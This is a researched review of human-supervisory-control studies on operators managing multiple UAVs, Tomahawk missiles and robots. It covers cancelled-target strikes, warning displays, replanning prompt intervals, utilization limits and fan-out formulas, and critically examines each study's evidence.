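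*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007), a journal article on the same experiment, concludes that overloaded operators do better when they concentrate on fewer aircraft for a while. The advice is sensible, but the two flight paths that illustrate it are weak evidence. According to the article, the first operator chose to focus on two aircraft at a time, whereas in the original report he gave up on one after becoming confused about it. The first operator may also have been less overloaded than the second to begin with.

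### Strikes on cancelled targets

Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the orders before an aircraft was due to attack it. The change arrived as a red message with a warning sound, and there was usually little time to act on it. If the aircraft attacked anyway, the researchers counted it as a wrongful strike. There was one wrongful strike in the sessions with 7 events and seven wrongful strikes in the sessions with 13 events (p = 0.034).

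The longer list of events included more cancelled targets, which explains part of the increase in wrongful strikes. Each of the 12 people nominally had two opportunities for a wrongful strike with 7 events and three with 13, or 24 and 36 in total, so the rates were about 4 and 19 percent. At a constant rate of 4 percent, the busier sessions would have produced one or two wrongful strikes instead of seven. The actual number of opportunities varied, however, because operators could not wrongly destroy a target that their aircraft never reached, which could happen when they fell badly behind.

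These errors show that operators may keep following the old plan even after an alert tells them of a new order. Except when firing was automatic, operators who made this mistake gave the order to fire after headquarters had withdrawn the target.

In their summary, Mitchell and colleagues write that the display with automatic firing had "a greater number of catastrophic events". They describe these as the destruction of friendly targets, although in the simulation they were targets that had been removed from the orders. They tested for a difference among the four displays and found none (p = 0.878). Later they state that the people using the table, who fired every weapon themselves, destroyed the most cancelled targets. The summary's claim can therefore mean only that the automatic-firing group had more wrongful strikes than the two middle groups in this sample. There were eight strikes among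 four groups of three people, so one careless person could have changed the ranking.

Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless see evidence of automation bias, accepting what a computer does without checking for signs that it is wrong. The figures provide little support for this, because the people with the table did no better, even though they had no automatic firing to trust. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that those people were overworked or were concentrating on a fixed routine of scanning the screens. That may be true, but overwork could also explain the other group's errors.

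The people with automatic firing also intervened themselves, correctly stopping 13 attacks. They used the veto box for only five of these and stopped the other eight by removing the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Automatic firing can still let a mistaken strike go ahead without anyone checking it, but this experiment is too small to show how serious that danger is in practice.

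### The warning display that backfired

The software searched the next 15 minutes for times when two or more aircraft would be arming, firing or photographing damage at once. It warned the operator of these busy periods by dimming the rest of the timeline, and a box beside each affected aircraft suggested which target to delay.

With 7 events, the people who had these warnings did about as well as everyone else. With 13, they had the lowest scores and did significantly worse than the people with automatic firing (p = 0.032). *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, 2007) reports that the people with warnings also did worse than those who had the same timeline without them (p = 0.027).

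The trouble centered on a button for requesting a later deadline. A simulated commander approved or refused each request, and the chance of approval depended on how early the request came:

chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Here t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made one minute ahead had a 12 percent chance of success, one made five minutes ahead had 49 percent, and one made 15 minutes ahead had 86 percent. Operators did not know the formula, but they knew that early requests were more likely to succeed. They had also been warned to use the button sparingly (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010, *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*).

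In the sessions with 13 events, people with the warnings made an average of 27 requests, or one about every 67 seconds. The average was 16 with the plain timeline, 12 with automatic firing and 5 with the table. Operators often kept asking for the same delay until they got it or the deadline arrived, while other aircraft needed their attention.

A successful request to delay a deadline could also make the aircraft late for later targets, because it moved the deadline back by at least 30 seconds. The software's advice solved one overlap at a time and sometimes created another later in the schedule. Operators who followed it were drawn into trying to fix the whole schedule at once, which Mitchell and colleagues call global optimization. Operators with the table asked for a delay only when they were about to miss a deadline. They never used delays to spread out busy periods, because they could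 not easily see those periods coming.

Warnings about the next five minutes were fairly reliable, but those about 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less so, since the plan was likely to change again. The display highlighted both in the same way. Under pressure, operators treated the problems as equally likely and spent time on some that might never happen.

People with either the plain timeline or the warnings neglected the map and often flew aircraft straight through threat areas. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed it was time to attack, then found the aircraft circling over the wrong target. People with the table had to keep comparing it with the mission clock on the map screen, so they looked at both the table and the map screen.

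The warning display had shorter interaction waits than the table or the plain timeline, but in the sessions with 13 events it had the longest waits due to lost awareness. A designer who measured only how quickly operators dealt with an aircraft after turning to it would have judged the display a success.

This explanation fits what the researchers saw, but the request counts are not enough to prove it, because people who were already falling behind would also have asked for more delays. Cummings and colleagues think that extra requests added to the workload and that the workload, in turn, made operators rely even more on the most conspicuous part of the display.

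They then tested a redesign on 15 new participants, using the same two levels of replanning. A dashed outline replaced the heavy highlighting. Some participants also had a star-shaped diagram for each aircraft, which showed late arrivals on one side and overlapping tasks on the other. These participants could tick a target to see the effect of a delay before requesting it. One version of the diagrams showed the effect on that aircraft alone, and another showed it on all four.

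The people who saw the effect on one aircraft performed best at both levels of replanning (p = 0.004). Those who saw the effect on all four did no better than people with only a timeline, despite having more information. They also ticked and unticked targets about twice as often, apparently because they struggled to compare the alternatives. The best performers requested few delays and concentrated on late arrivals. That was the right priority, because a late aircraft was certain to miss its target, whereas an operator might still manage two overlapping tasks.

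The result supports the idea that information about the whole schedule can overwhelm an operator who has little time. It does not confirm that the original warnings were harmful, because Cummings and colleagues did not test that display again.

### Whether the number of events or their overlap did the damage

Only three people used each display, so one unusually good or bad operator could have skewed a group's results. The comparison between 7 and 13 events is more reliable because all 12 people did both sessions, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. But there was only one scenario at each level, so a few awkward events could have affected the result. The participants were also beginners. Mitchell and colleagues expected more training to reduce the waiting due to lost awareness, though they thought this would remain the largest kind of waiting.

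The busier sessions also differed in two ways, with more events and some of them close together. Groups of events arrived about every three minutes in both kinds of session, so most of the extra events seem to have come within the groups. The harm may therefore have come from the number of changes, from having to handle several at once, or from both.

If the number of changes overloads operators, they need software that handles more of them without their help. If the problem is that changes overlap, it might be enough to delay a less urgent one for a minute while the operator finishes another. Researchers could test this by comparing sessions in which 13 events are spread evenly through the half hour with sessions in which 7 events come in clusters.

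## Prompts to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

In the experiment with four aircraft, replanning began when the orders or the enemy's defenses changed. It can also begin when the software finds a better schedule, which a modern planner can do every few seconds, so someone has to decide how often the operator should review a new schedule. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) compared intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. They concluded that rapid replanning can overload the operator and make the whole system perform worse.

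### The simulator and its schedule display

The experiment used OPS-USERS, the search-and-destroy simulator described earlier. The operator had two rotary-wing drones, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone (Hart, 2010, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*). Thirty-three people each did three ten-minute sessions, one at each interval, in an order that varied from person to person. When a vehicle found one of the ten hidden targets, the operator had to search an image for the target's symbol, label the target hostile, friendly or unknown, and give it a priority.

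The researchers held back the planner's prompts until the set interval had passed, to control how much work the prompts created. A prompt then appeared only if the planner had a schedule it scored higher than the current one. Operators could ignore the prompt, and could open the schedule display whenever they liked.

The display showed three schedules side by side: the one the vehicles were following on the left, a working copy the operator could change in the middle, and the planner's proposal on the right. For each schedule, a rectangle showed how much of the map the vehicles would search, and three bars showed what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would complete. If the planner had left out a task the operator wanted, the operator could drag it into the working copy. The planner then tried to fit it in, sometimes by dropping another task, and the bars changed to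 show the effect.

### How much time the prompts take

Suppose that an operator needs 15 seconds to open the display, compare the schedules and decide. That figure is an assumption, but the same calculation works for any other:

share of time spent replanning = time per comparison ÷ time between prompts

| Prompt every | Prompts in 10 minutes | If a comparison takes 10 seconds | If it takes 15 seconds | If it takes 20 seconds |
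|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 45 seconds | 13 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| 120 seconds | 5 | 8% | 12.5% | 17% |

If each comparison takes 15 seconds, an operator who answers every prompt at the 30-second interval spends half of a ten-minute session on schedules. That leaves 20 percent of the session, or two minutes, for everything else before the operator reaches the 70 percent utilization ceiling mentioned earlier. The 120-second interval leaves almost six minutes.

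Each comparison probably helps less as the prompts become more frequent, because less has changed since the last one. The calculation also leaves out the time operators need to resume the interrupted task, so it understates the burden of the prompts.

The results went in the direction the arithmetic predicts. Looking back on the experiment, Clare and colleagues report that shorter intervals significantly increased utilization and that both the operators and the system performed worse. Every participant worked at all three intervals, so differences between people cannot explain these results.

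### Operators who followed the prompts

At least a third of the operators ignored the set intervals and replanned when they chose. Those who consistently answered the prompts became known as "consenters", and Cummings, Clare and Hart describe them as being in consensus with the planner. They agreed with the planner only about when to look at a new schedule, and could still reject the schedule after looking at it.

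In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) found that consenters, the operators who obeyed more of the prompts to replan, performed significantly better and had a lower workload. They were less busy because operators who ignored the prompts could still replan, and the ones who did badly tended to replan rapidly. At 15 seconds per comparison, someone who opens the display every 25 seconds spends 60 percent of the session using it, even if the planner prompts them only every two minutes.

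Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who ignore the prompts and rapidly replan increase their own workload and reduce the vehicles' performance. The conclusion about workload is convincing because every extra comparison takes time. The conclusion about mission results is less certain because the researchers assigned the intervals, but the operators chose whether to follow them.

Consenters may simply have been better at the task. People with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the planner, and they performed better. Perhaps they read the display faster, which would have raised their scores and given them more time to answer prompts. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft in general, which people presumably held before the experiment. And an operator who has already fallen behind may ignore a prompt for lack of time.

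Operators might also replan rapidly because they disagree with the planner. The planner frustrated about 35 percent of the participants, and some did not always understand what it was doing. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and another described a clash between what they wanted the drones to do and what the algorithm decided. Operators who disagree with the planner have a good reason to keep reopening the display and trying again. Answering only the planner's prompts would save them time, but the planner would still not take their priorities into account.

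Cummings and colleagues suggest using their findings to select and train operators. Selection makes sense if consenters are a different kind of person, but training people to follow the prompts makes sense only if following them causes the better results. Researchers could test whether it does by telling a randomly chosen half of the operators to answer every prompt and letting the other half replan when they like.

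### A dial for the interval

Because so many people had ignored the fixed intervals, Clare and colleagues added a dial that let operators set the time between prompts to anything from 1 to 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people did three 15-minute sessions each. The dial started at 30 seconds in one session, 45 in another and 120 in the third, in a varied order.

Twenty of the participants were men, the average age was just under 24, and about a third had military experience. They all knew the simulator before they tried the dial. Sixteen had taken part in an earlier experiment at least a month before, and the other 13 had half an hour of practice just before.

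Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, or 62 percent. Those who used it changed the setting an average of 2.4 times in a session. Only two people never used it. The table shows the final settings. The averages leave out sessions in which the operator turned the prompts off at any point, and the final settings leave out the four sessions that ended with them off.

| | Started at 30 seconds | Started at 45 seconds | Started at 120 seconds |
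|---|---|---|---|
| People who never moved the dial | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Average setting over the session (mean) | 65 | 70 | 102 |
| Average setting over the session (median) | 30 | 45 | 93 |
| Final setting (mean) | 71 | 81 | 94 |
| Final setting (median) | 30 | 45 | 68.5 |

The starting value clearly mattered. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, meaning that an arbitrary first number influenced the number people went on to choose. The difference in average settings was highly significant (p < 0.001), but part of it is built into the measure. The researchers weighted each setting by how long it was in force. If someone started at 30 seconds, waited five minutes and then moved the dial to 90 seconds for the remaining ten, the average would be:

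(30 × 5 + 90 × 10) ÷ 15 = 70 seconds

This person wanted 90 seconds, but the average is lower because it includes the time before the change. The final setting avoids that problem, and it showed a weaker effect (p = 0.041). That result still includes the people who never moved the dial, who were more than a third of the group when it started at 30 or 45 seconds. So the framing effect may come largely from people leaving the default alone. The default still matters to designers, since many operators will keep it.

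The average time between actual replans did not differ significantly between the three starting values (p = 0.466). This may explain why Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, reported that operators favored particular intervals wherever they started. That finding and the framing effect seem to conflict, but they can both be true if people replanned at a preferred pace and left the alert interval at a different setting.

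The starting value did affect how much operators differed from one another. The standard deviation of their average replanning intervals was 6.5 seconds when the dial started at 30 seconds, 9.5 at 45 and 13 at 120 (p < 0.001). Nearly everyone replanned rapidly when prompts were frequent, but only some people did when prompts were infrequent.

The correlation between the interval operators set and the interval at which they replanned was only 0.325, although Clare and colleagues write that the two "aligned closely". The setting therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation, and many operators were evidently still replanning for reasons of their own.

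### Worse results without more measured work

The starting interval had a strong effect on some of the mission results and no significant effect on workload:

| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | Fewest when starting at 30 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Time targets were tracked | Least when starting at 30 seconds | < 0.001 |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Most when starting at 45 seconds | < 0.001 |
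| Area searched | No significant difference | 0.214 |
| Utilization | No significant difference | 0.318 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | No significant difference | 0.931 |

This is puzzling because, if frequent prompts hurt performance by making people busier, the operators who did worse should also have been busier, as they were in the 2010 experiment.

One possible explanation is that the prompts created work that nobody measured. Utilization does not count the attention an operator spends hearing a tone, remembering that a schedule is waiting and deciding to finish the current task first. With the dial left at 30 seconds, an operator could be interrupted this way up to 30 times in 15 minutes, compared with seven times at 120 seconds. However, the operators did not rate themselves as any busier, which gives this explanation little support.

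The timing of the replans may also have mattered more than their number. Of two operators who each replan 20 times, one may do so when a new target appears and the other when a tone sounds. Or performance may have suffered in the first few minutes, before people turned the dial. All the targets were hidden at the start, and finding a target late leaves less time to track and destroy it.

Clare and colleagues found no significant correlation between operators' average dial setting and any of the mission results, which weakens these explanations. If frequent prompts made operators perform worse, those who kept the dial at longer settings should have done better.

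Differences between the scenarios could also explain this pattern. Each person did three different scenarios, which the researchers describe as similar in difficulty. They varied the order of the starting intervals, but they do not say whether each scenario always came with the same interval. If the 30-second scenario had targets that were harder to find, people would have found fewer of them even with the same workload, pace of replanning and area searched. A scenario with easier hostile targets could also explain why the middle interval was best for destroying them. Varying the order would not correct for this, because the harder scenario would still come with the short interval.

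The mission results are weak evidence that frequent early prompts do harm, unless the researchers mixed the scenarios across intervals. The fixed-interval experiment is better evidence because the extra workload there could plausibly explain the worse performance.

Clare and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference in workload to the dial, which they say allowed operators to moderate their own workload. But nobody in the experiment worked without a dial, so this conclusion depends on a comparison with the 2010 experiment, which had shorter sessions and different participants. In 33 of the 87 sessions the operator never moved the dial, so the prompts came at fixed intervals, as they had in 2010. If the dial evened out the workload, the difference found in 2010 should still appear in those sessions, but Clare and colleagues do not report whether it did.

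Their statistical test was also poorly suited to finding a difference. It treated the 87 sessions as if they came from 87 people, when each person did three. A test that compared each person's three sessions with one another would probably have been more sensitive. The differences in targets found and destroyed were large enough to show up anyway, but the test could have missed a moderate difference in utilization.

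The dial did not improve overall performance, as Clare and colleagues acknowledge, and adjusting it gives the operator one more thing to think about. The case for including one is that people differ in how often they want to look at schedules, and a designer cannot know their preferences in advance.

### Two minutes was too long for most people

Operators replanned more often than the longest interval required, which suggests that prompting was not only a burden. In the 2010 experiment, even the consenters could not keep to 120 seconds. When the dial started at 120, 21 of the 29 people changed the setting, more than at either of the shorter intervals, and on average they shortened it.

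Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom may be the reason, but people may also have had something to replan. The 2010 sessions had ten targets in ten minutes, so an operator who waited two minutes for a prompt could easily have found two new targets by then, and opening the display early would have been sensible. The records of when people replanned could show which explanation is right, since bored operators would replan in quiet periods and busy ones just after something had changed.

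Hart tested boredom more directly by slowing down the same simulator. The vehicles moved a tenth as fast, only four targets appeared in four hours, and the prompts came every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The required work should have kept people busy for only 15, 10 or 5 percent of the time. They sat in groups of three, each with a separate mission, and could read magazines, use the internet or talk. Hart had complete data for 30 people.

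Operators spent most of the session distracted. But whichever interval they had, they tended toward about the same utilization, well above what the mission required. When they had too little to do, they found extra work. This fits the idea that operators have a preferred pace, so a designer who halves the number of prompts should not expect to halve the time spent on replanning.

The widely cited Yerkes-Dodson law holds that people perform worse when they are underworked as well as overworked. But Hart found that low workload did not necessarily hurt performance. People who paid more attention did better, especially at tracking.

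Busier operators did better at finding and destroying targets, but they hindered the automation's ability to track them. Maere and Clare found something similar in the sessions with a dial, where more replanning went with more targets destroyed and poorer tracking. A likely reason is that tracking requires a vehicle to stay with its target, while a new schedule may send it elsewhere. If so, an operator who must not lose sight of a target should change the schedule less often than one who has to clear an area of hostile targets quickly.

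### Prompting when something has changed

Prompts on a fixed timer arrive at the same rate in quiet and busy periods. In *When does a human replan?*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2018) propose other triggers as well, for a single robot that has to cross an area with obstacles and enemies. The person first chooses how to balance speed, stealth and fuel. As the robot moves, its software keeps calculating an alternative path. It can prompt the person to choose between the two paths at regular intervals, when the current path no longer matches the chosen balance, or when the alternative takes a substantially different route. The person can also stop the robot at any time and switch paths.

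The software detects a mismatch by comparing the weights the person gave to each objective with the path's scores on those objectives. It uses cosine similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 when the two sets of numbers are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge.

Suppose that someone gives speed a weight of 0.2 and stealth a weight of 0.8, and the chosen path scores exactly 0.2 and 0.8. The similarity is 1. An enemy then moves close to the path and its stealth score drops to 0.1:

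similarity = (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (√(0.2² + 0.8²) × √(0.2² + 0.1²)) = 0.65

If the designers had set the threshold at 0.9, the robot would now ask the person to consider the new path.

The measure compares the proportions of the scores and ignores how good the path is overall. If both scores fell by half, to 0.1 and 0.4, the similarity would still be 1 and no prompt would appear, although the path had become much slower and more exposed. The measure also cannot detect when a path departs from a wish that the person had no way to express.

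Two paths count as the same kind of route if one could slide across the map into the other without crossing an obstacle. A path north of a building and a path south of it are therefore different kinds, even if they score equally well. This test can reveal choices that the formula would treat as ties, such as which side of a village to pass.

Shaikh and Goodrich, in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, then asked 50 people online about the three kinds of prompt. Each person saw nine images, three for each kind of prompt, of a simulated robot that had stopped to ask for advice. They rated how satisfied they were that it had asked and how likely they were to recommend the new path, on scales from 1 (most favorable) to 5 (least favorable). The average rating was 2.87 for prompts set by the clock, 1.82 for those triggered by a mismatch with the chosen balance and 1.81 for those triggered by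 a different route. Clock prompts differed significantly from the other two on both scales.

The result is plausible but provides little evidence about workload. The participants looked at pictures of one robot and had nothing else to do, so an unnecessary prompt was almost no burden. There were only three images of each kind, and the ratings depended heavily on the situation. Satisfaction with the first clock prompt averaged 2.04, about as favorable as for many other prompts, while the other two clock prompts averaged 3.42 and 3.32. People seem to have minded a clock prompt mainly when it interrupted them for no good reason.

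Prompts triggered by events can bunch together when one person supervises several vehicles. A single enemy movement could spoil three paths and set off three prompts within seconds, just when the operator is busiest. Clock prompts are at least spread out. Shaikh and Goodrich foresaw that frequent prompts could irritate people, and planned to allow no two event prompts in a row without a clock prompt between them. OPS-USERS also combined the two ideas, since prompts could appear only at times set by the clock, and whether there was anything to show depended on the planner's score.

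A combination of this kind looks more promising for several vehicles than either method alone. Urgent changes could interrupt the operator at once, while small improvements could wait for a quiet moment. Neither the surveys nor the experiments with OPS-USERS tested such a design.

### Whether the operator improves on the planner

Prompting the operator this often is worthwhile only if their judgment improves the plan. Otherwise the software could adopt its own schedules and leave the operator to identify targets and approve weapons.

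The evidence from OPS-USERS is limited. According to Hart, earlier work showed that systems with a human operator search the whole map more reliably than purely automated ones. The vehicles' software chooses where to search, but an operator can see an empty corner of the map and create a task there. This helps with only one of the mission's goals, and the operator could do it without comparing schedules every 30 seconds.

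The simulator also showed operators a graph of the score the planner predicted for the mission and the score achieved so far. The designers interpreted an achieved score above the predicted one as a sign that the operator had improved on the planner's schedule, but the prediction could also have been too low, or the vehicles could have found a target by luck. Testing whether the operator had improved on the schedule would require running the same scenario with the planner's schedules accepted automatically.

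Research on other planning problems is mixed. In a vehicle-routing study by Scott, Lesh and Klau, which Clare summarizes, people could get better results by guiding an algorithm, but their methods and success varied. Bruni and Cummings had people match Tomahawk missiles to planned missions, either with a search algorithm they could adjust or by a more manual method. The plans were equally good, but people needed fewer steps with the algorithm. Because both methods involved a person, the comparison doesn't show whether people improve on the algorithm's own plans.

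The consenters did better than people who replanned on their own schedule, but nobody compared them with a planner that needed no consent. Their success therefore fits both the view that good operators catch the planner's mistakes and the view that they mostly don't interfere with it.

A schedule that differs from the last one only by a slightly higher score rarely needs human judgment. Prompting the operator to review such a schedule every 30 seconds uses time they could spend on the camera imagery, which does need that judgment.

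## Retargeting missiles in flight and the limit on vehicles per operator

The replanning experiments described so far gave each operator no more than four vehicles, so they cannot show how the work grows as the number of vehicles increases. Research for the US Navy varied that number. The Navy can fire a Tomahawk cruise missile at a target more than 1,000 miles away, but crews could not redirect earlier versions after launch. The Tactical Tomahawk can accept a new target in flight, so somebody has to watch the missiles and decide which to divert when the orders change.

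### Eight, 12 or 16 missiles

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulator. The operators redirected missiles to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks of varying complexity. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and had significantly worse situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compare this with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft do worse than those handling 10 or 11.

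*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the simulator used in what appears to be the same experiment. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with bars for each missile's launch time, time of impact and remaining fuel. The other screen had a chat window and a table called the decision matrix, which listed the missiles the operator could still redirect and the options for each. Operators received questions in the chat window, such as which missile could reach a certain target soonest. As in the experiment with four aircraft, the speed of their answers was used to measure workload, and the accuracy to measure situation awareness. Workload was higher when people were redirecting missiles than when they were only monitoring them, and it rose with the number of missiles.

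Most of the work came from redirecting missiles, so 16 is not a general limit. A missile that keeps its original target needs little from the operator. More frequent new orders could presumably overload someone with 12 missiles, while less frequent ones might leave 16 manageable. The experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, so the decline could have begun anywhere between 12 and 16.

The 2004 article reports no significant difference in situation awareness between levels of workload, but Cummings suspected that the chat questions were too insensitive to detect one or were distracting people. The result is also hard to reconcile with the later finding that awareness fell with 16 missiles, although the two analyses may have divided the data differently.

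The other reason is that a later study did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave 42 university students the same three numbers of missiles, with or without the decision matrix. The matrix helped, but the earlier estimates were not confirmed. Students may have differed from Navy personnel in ways that hid the effect, so this does not refute the Navy result, but it makes 16 a weaker basis for deciding how many missiles to give one person.

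### How firm the 70 percent ceiling is

Cummings and Guerlain also concluded that 70 percent utilization is a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance. They said only that the figure could apply to other systems and help with staffing decisions. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) are less cautious in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, where they write that several studies have demonstrated significantly worse performance above 70 percent.

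An experiment that tests only three numbers of missiles cannot locate a threshold very precisely. If people were busy 60 percent of the time with 12 missiles and 80 percent with 16, for example, any threshold between those two figures would fit the results equally well. The researchers chose the number of missiles, but they could not directly choose how busy each person was. Slow operators take longer over each task, which raises their utilization, and they may also perform worse for other reasons. More missiles also give operators more to remember and compare, and utilization doesn't measure all of that work.

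There is still a good reason to expect trouble well before 100 percent. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, a standard formula gives the average time a task waits before someone starts on it. It applies when tasks arrive at random, vary in length in a particular way, and go to one person in order of arrival:

average wait = average task time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

If a task takes 30 seconds on average, the waits are:

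| Utilization | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 80% | 120 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds |

The waits lengthen increasingly fast, but they do not jump at 70 percent. By this formula, a mission that can tolerate a two-minute wait could run at 80 percent, while one that can tolerate only 30 seconds could not go above 50 percent. The 70 percent ceiling is a useful rule of thumb, but the missile data do not establish that human operators have a fixed limit there.

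### From neglect time to fan-out

Utilization alone cannot show how many vehicles one person could supervise, so researchers usually start with two other quantities, neglect time and interaction time. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the average time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the average time the operator then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

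Suppose that every vehicle in a team has a neglect time of 300 seconds and an interaction time of 30. Once the operator has dealt with the first vehicle, it can work alone for 300 seconds. Ten interactions of 30 seconds fit into that time, so the operator can deal with ten other vehicles and get back to the first just as it needs help again. That makes 11 vehicles in all:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 300 ÷ 30 + 1 = 11

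If the answer is a fraction, the operator can supervise only the whole number below it.

Each of these vehicles takes 30 seconds of the operator's time out of every 330, or about 9 percent, so 11 vehicles would take all of it. Keeping utilization below 70 percent would reduce the limit to seven.

If the designer lets a drone drift further off course before someone has to correct it, neglect time is longer and one person can supervise more drones, but each drone performs worse on average. Crandall and colleagues also expect a robot to need help sooner in a cluttered area with many possible routes than in an open one. A vehicle that someone steers by hand has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to 1.

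For a team of different vehicles, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose two of the drones above work with a ground robot that gets stuck after 50 seconds. The drones need 60 seconds of attention in total, so the team fails the test. But the operator could return to the ground robot after each drone, leaving it alone for only 30 seconds at a time. The test can therefore reject a team that the operator could manage by choosing a good order.

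### Adding the time that vehicles wait

This calculation assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. In the experiment with four aircraft, operators often didn't, mainly because they had not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add wait time to the divisor:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time here means only queue waits and waits due to lost awareness, because interaction time already covers the rest.

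If each vehicle in the example waits 45 seconds on average before it gets attention, the limit falls from 11 to 5. Replanning events reduce it further. If a vehicle needs help about once every 300 seconds for its own reasons, and new orders affect it just as often, it now needs the operator about once every 150 seconds:

| | Neglect time | Interaction time | Wait time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
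| No waiting | 300 s | 30 s | 0 s | 11 |
| With waiting | 300 s | 30 s | 45 s | 5 |
| With waiting and replanning | 150 s | 30 s | 45 s | 3 |

The real effect of replanning could easily be worse. Working out a new plan may take longer than making a routine correction, and the other vehicles wait in the meantime. If the average interaction also rose to 60 seconds, the limit would fall to 2 vehicles per operator.

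Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to the experiment with four aircraft. Including wait time lowered the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 percent, mainly because of lost awareness. Even with automatic firing, it lowered the prediction by 36 percent. They present the new formula's result as a more conservative upper limit, not as the exact number of vehicles a person could control.

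The adjustment makes more sense for the time an operator spends working out which aircraft needs help than for the time an aircraft spends in a queue. If the operator takes 45 seconds to choose an aircraft, none gets any help in that time, so it is reasonable to add those seconds to the interaction time. But an aircraft in a queue waits because the operator is busy with another aircraft. The original formula already counts that work as the other aircraft's interaction time, so adding the queueing time counts some of it twice.

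Waiting also depends on the number of vehicles, which the formula is supposed to predict. Mitchell and colleagues measured waits with four aircraft, and the waits would probably be longer with eight. Using the four-aircraft waits to predict the performance of a larger team could therefore make that team look more manageable than it is.

### Clustered events and joint plans

Neglect, interaction and wait times are averages, so a team that is manageable on average can still be unmanageable for a few minutes when replanning events arrive in a cluster. If a new threat area cuts across the routes of all five vehicles in the second row of the table, and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the first vehicle gets help at once and the last waits two minutes. The average wait is 60 seconds, compared with 45 seconds in the example, even if the operator notices everything immediately and never hesitates.

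Queueing models can represent these clusters because they follow individual tasks. *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (Mobility Engineering Technology, 2014), by three Navy researchers, describes a simulation in which one person defends an oil platform with aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. The operator sends a boat to an unknown vessel and, when the boat arrives, identifies the vessel from a picture. If it is hostile, the operator assigns an underwater vehicle to attack it, then gives another command when that vehicle gets there. One unknown vessel can require the operator's attention four times, with delays while the vehicles travel. If several vessels appear together, they can cause a second rush of work when the boats reach them. The article reports no measurements of how well the model predicts overload.

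The fan-out formula also treats the vehicles as independent. Crandall and colleagues take this to mean that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. Missiles that the operator can redirect are not independent in this sense. To hit an urgent target, the operator has to compare the missiles that could reach it and decide which of their original targets matters least. The comparison may take longer with more missiles in the air.

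For example, suppose each decision takes 10 seconds plus 5 seconds for every missile. With four missiles, a decision takes 30 seconds, as in the earlier example. With eight, it takes 50 seconds. The first missile can be left for only 300 seconds, but the operator would need 350 to deal with the other seven. The limit without any waiting would be 7 instead of 11.

Joint planning can also save work. In OPS-USERS, the operator can keep several vehicles working by approving one task list. If the formula counts that decision once for each vehicle, it will underestimate how many vehicles the operator can supervise.

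### Choosing the wrong vehicle

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue that neglect time and interaction time are too crude to predict much of what happens in these teams. They add how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle and which one the operator chooses. Their method uses records of earlier sessions to estimate both, along with how vehicles behave with and without attention, and then simulates whole missions. It no longer assumes a perfect operator, though it still requires the vehicles to be independent.

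In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), sixteen people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots through an unknown building to collect 22 tokens in eight minutes. Each person worked with every team size, in varied order. To pick up a token, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining camera imagery. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

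Scores were highest with four to six robots. The number of tokens collected peaked at about six, while the number of robots lost kept rising. A separate experiment with 12 people showed the same trend.

Operators with eight robots could have left two idle and probably scored about as well as they did with six. Three people used fewer robots, but most didn't. On average, operators sent more than six into the building in the first minute. Replanning increased sharply in the last minute as they tried to get out robots that had not yet collected anything, and they often ran out of time. Their own earlier decisions had created this extra replanning, without any new orders or changes in the building.

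If operators choose badly, software could choose for them. Crandall and colleagues used their model to search for the best order in which to serve the robots. They divided the mission into eight one-minute periods and sorted the robots into five states, such as needing help with a token. The software could rank the five states in 120 ways for each minute, giving about 43 quadrillion policies for the whole mission. In a second experiment, they tested ways of using the computed policy to help operators.

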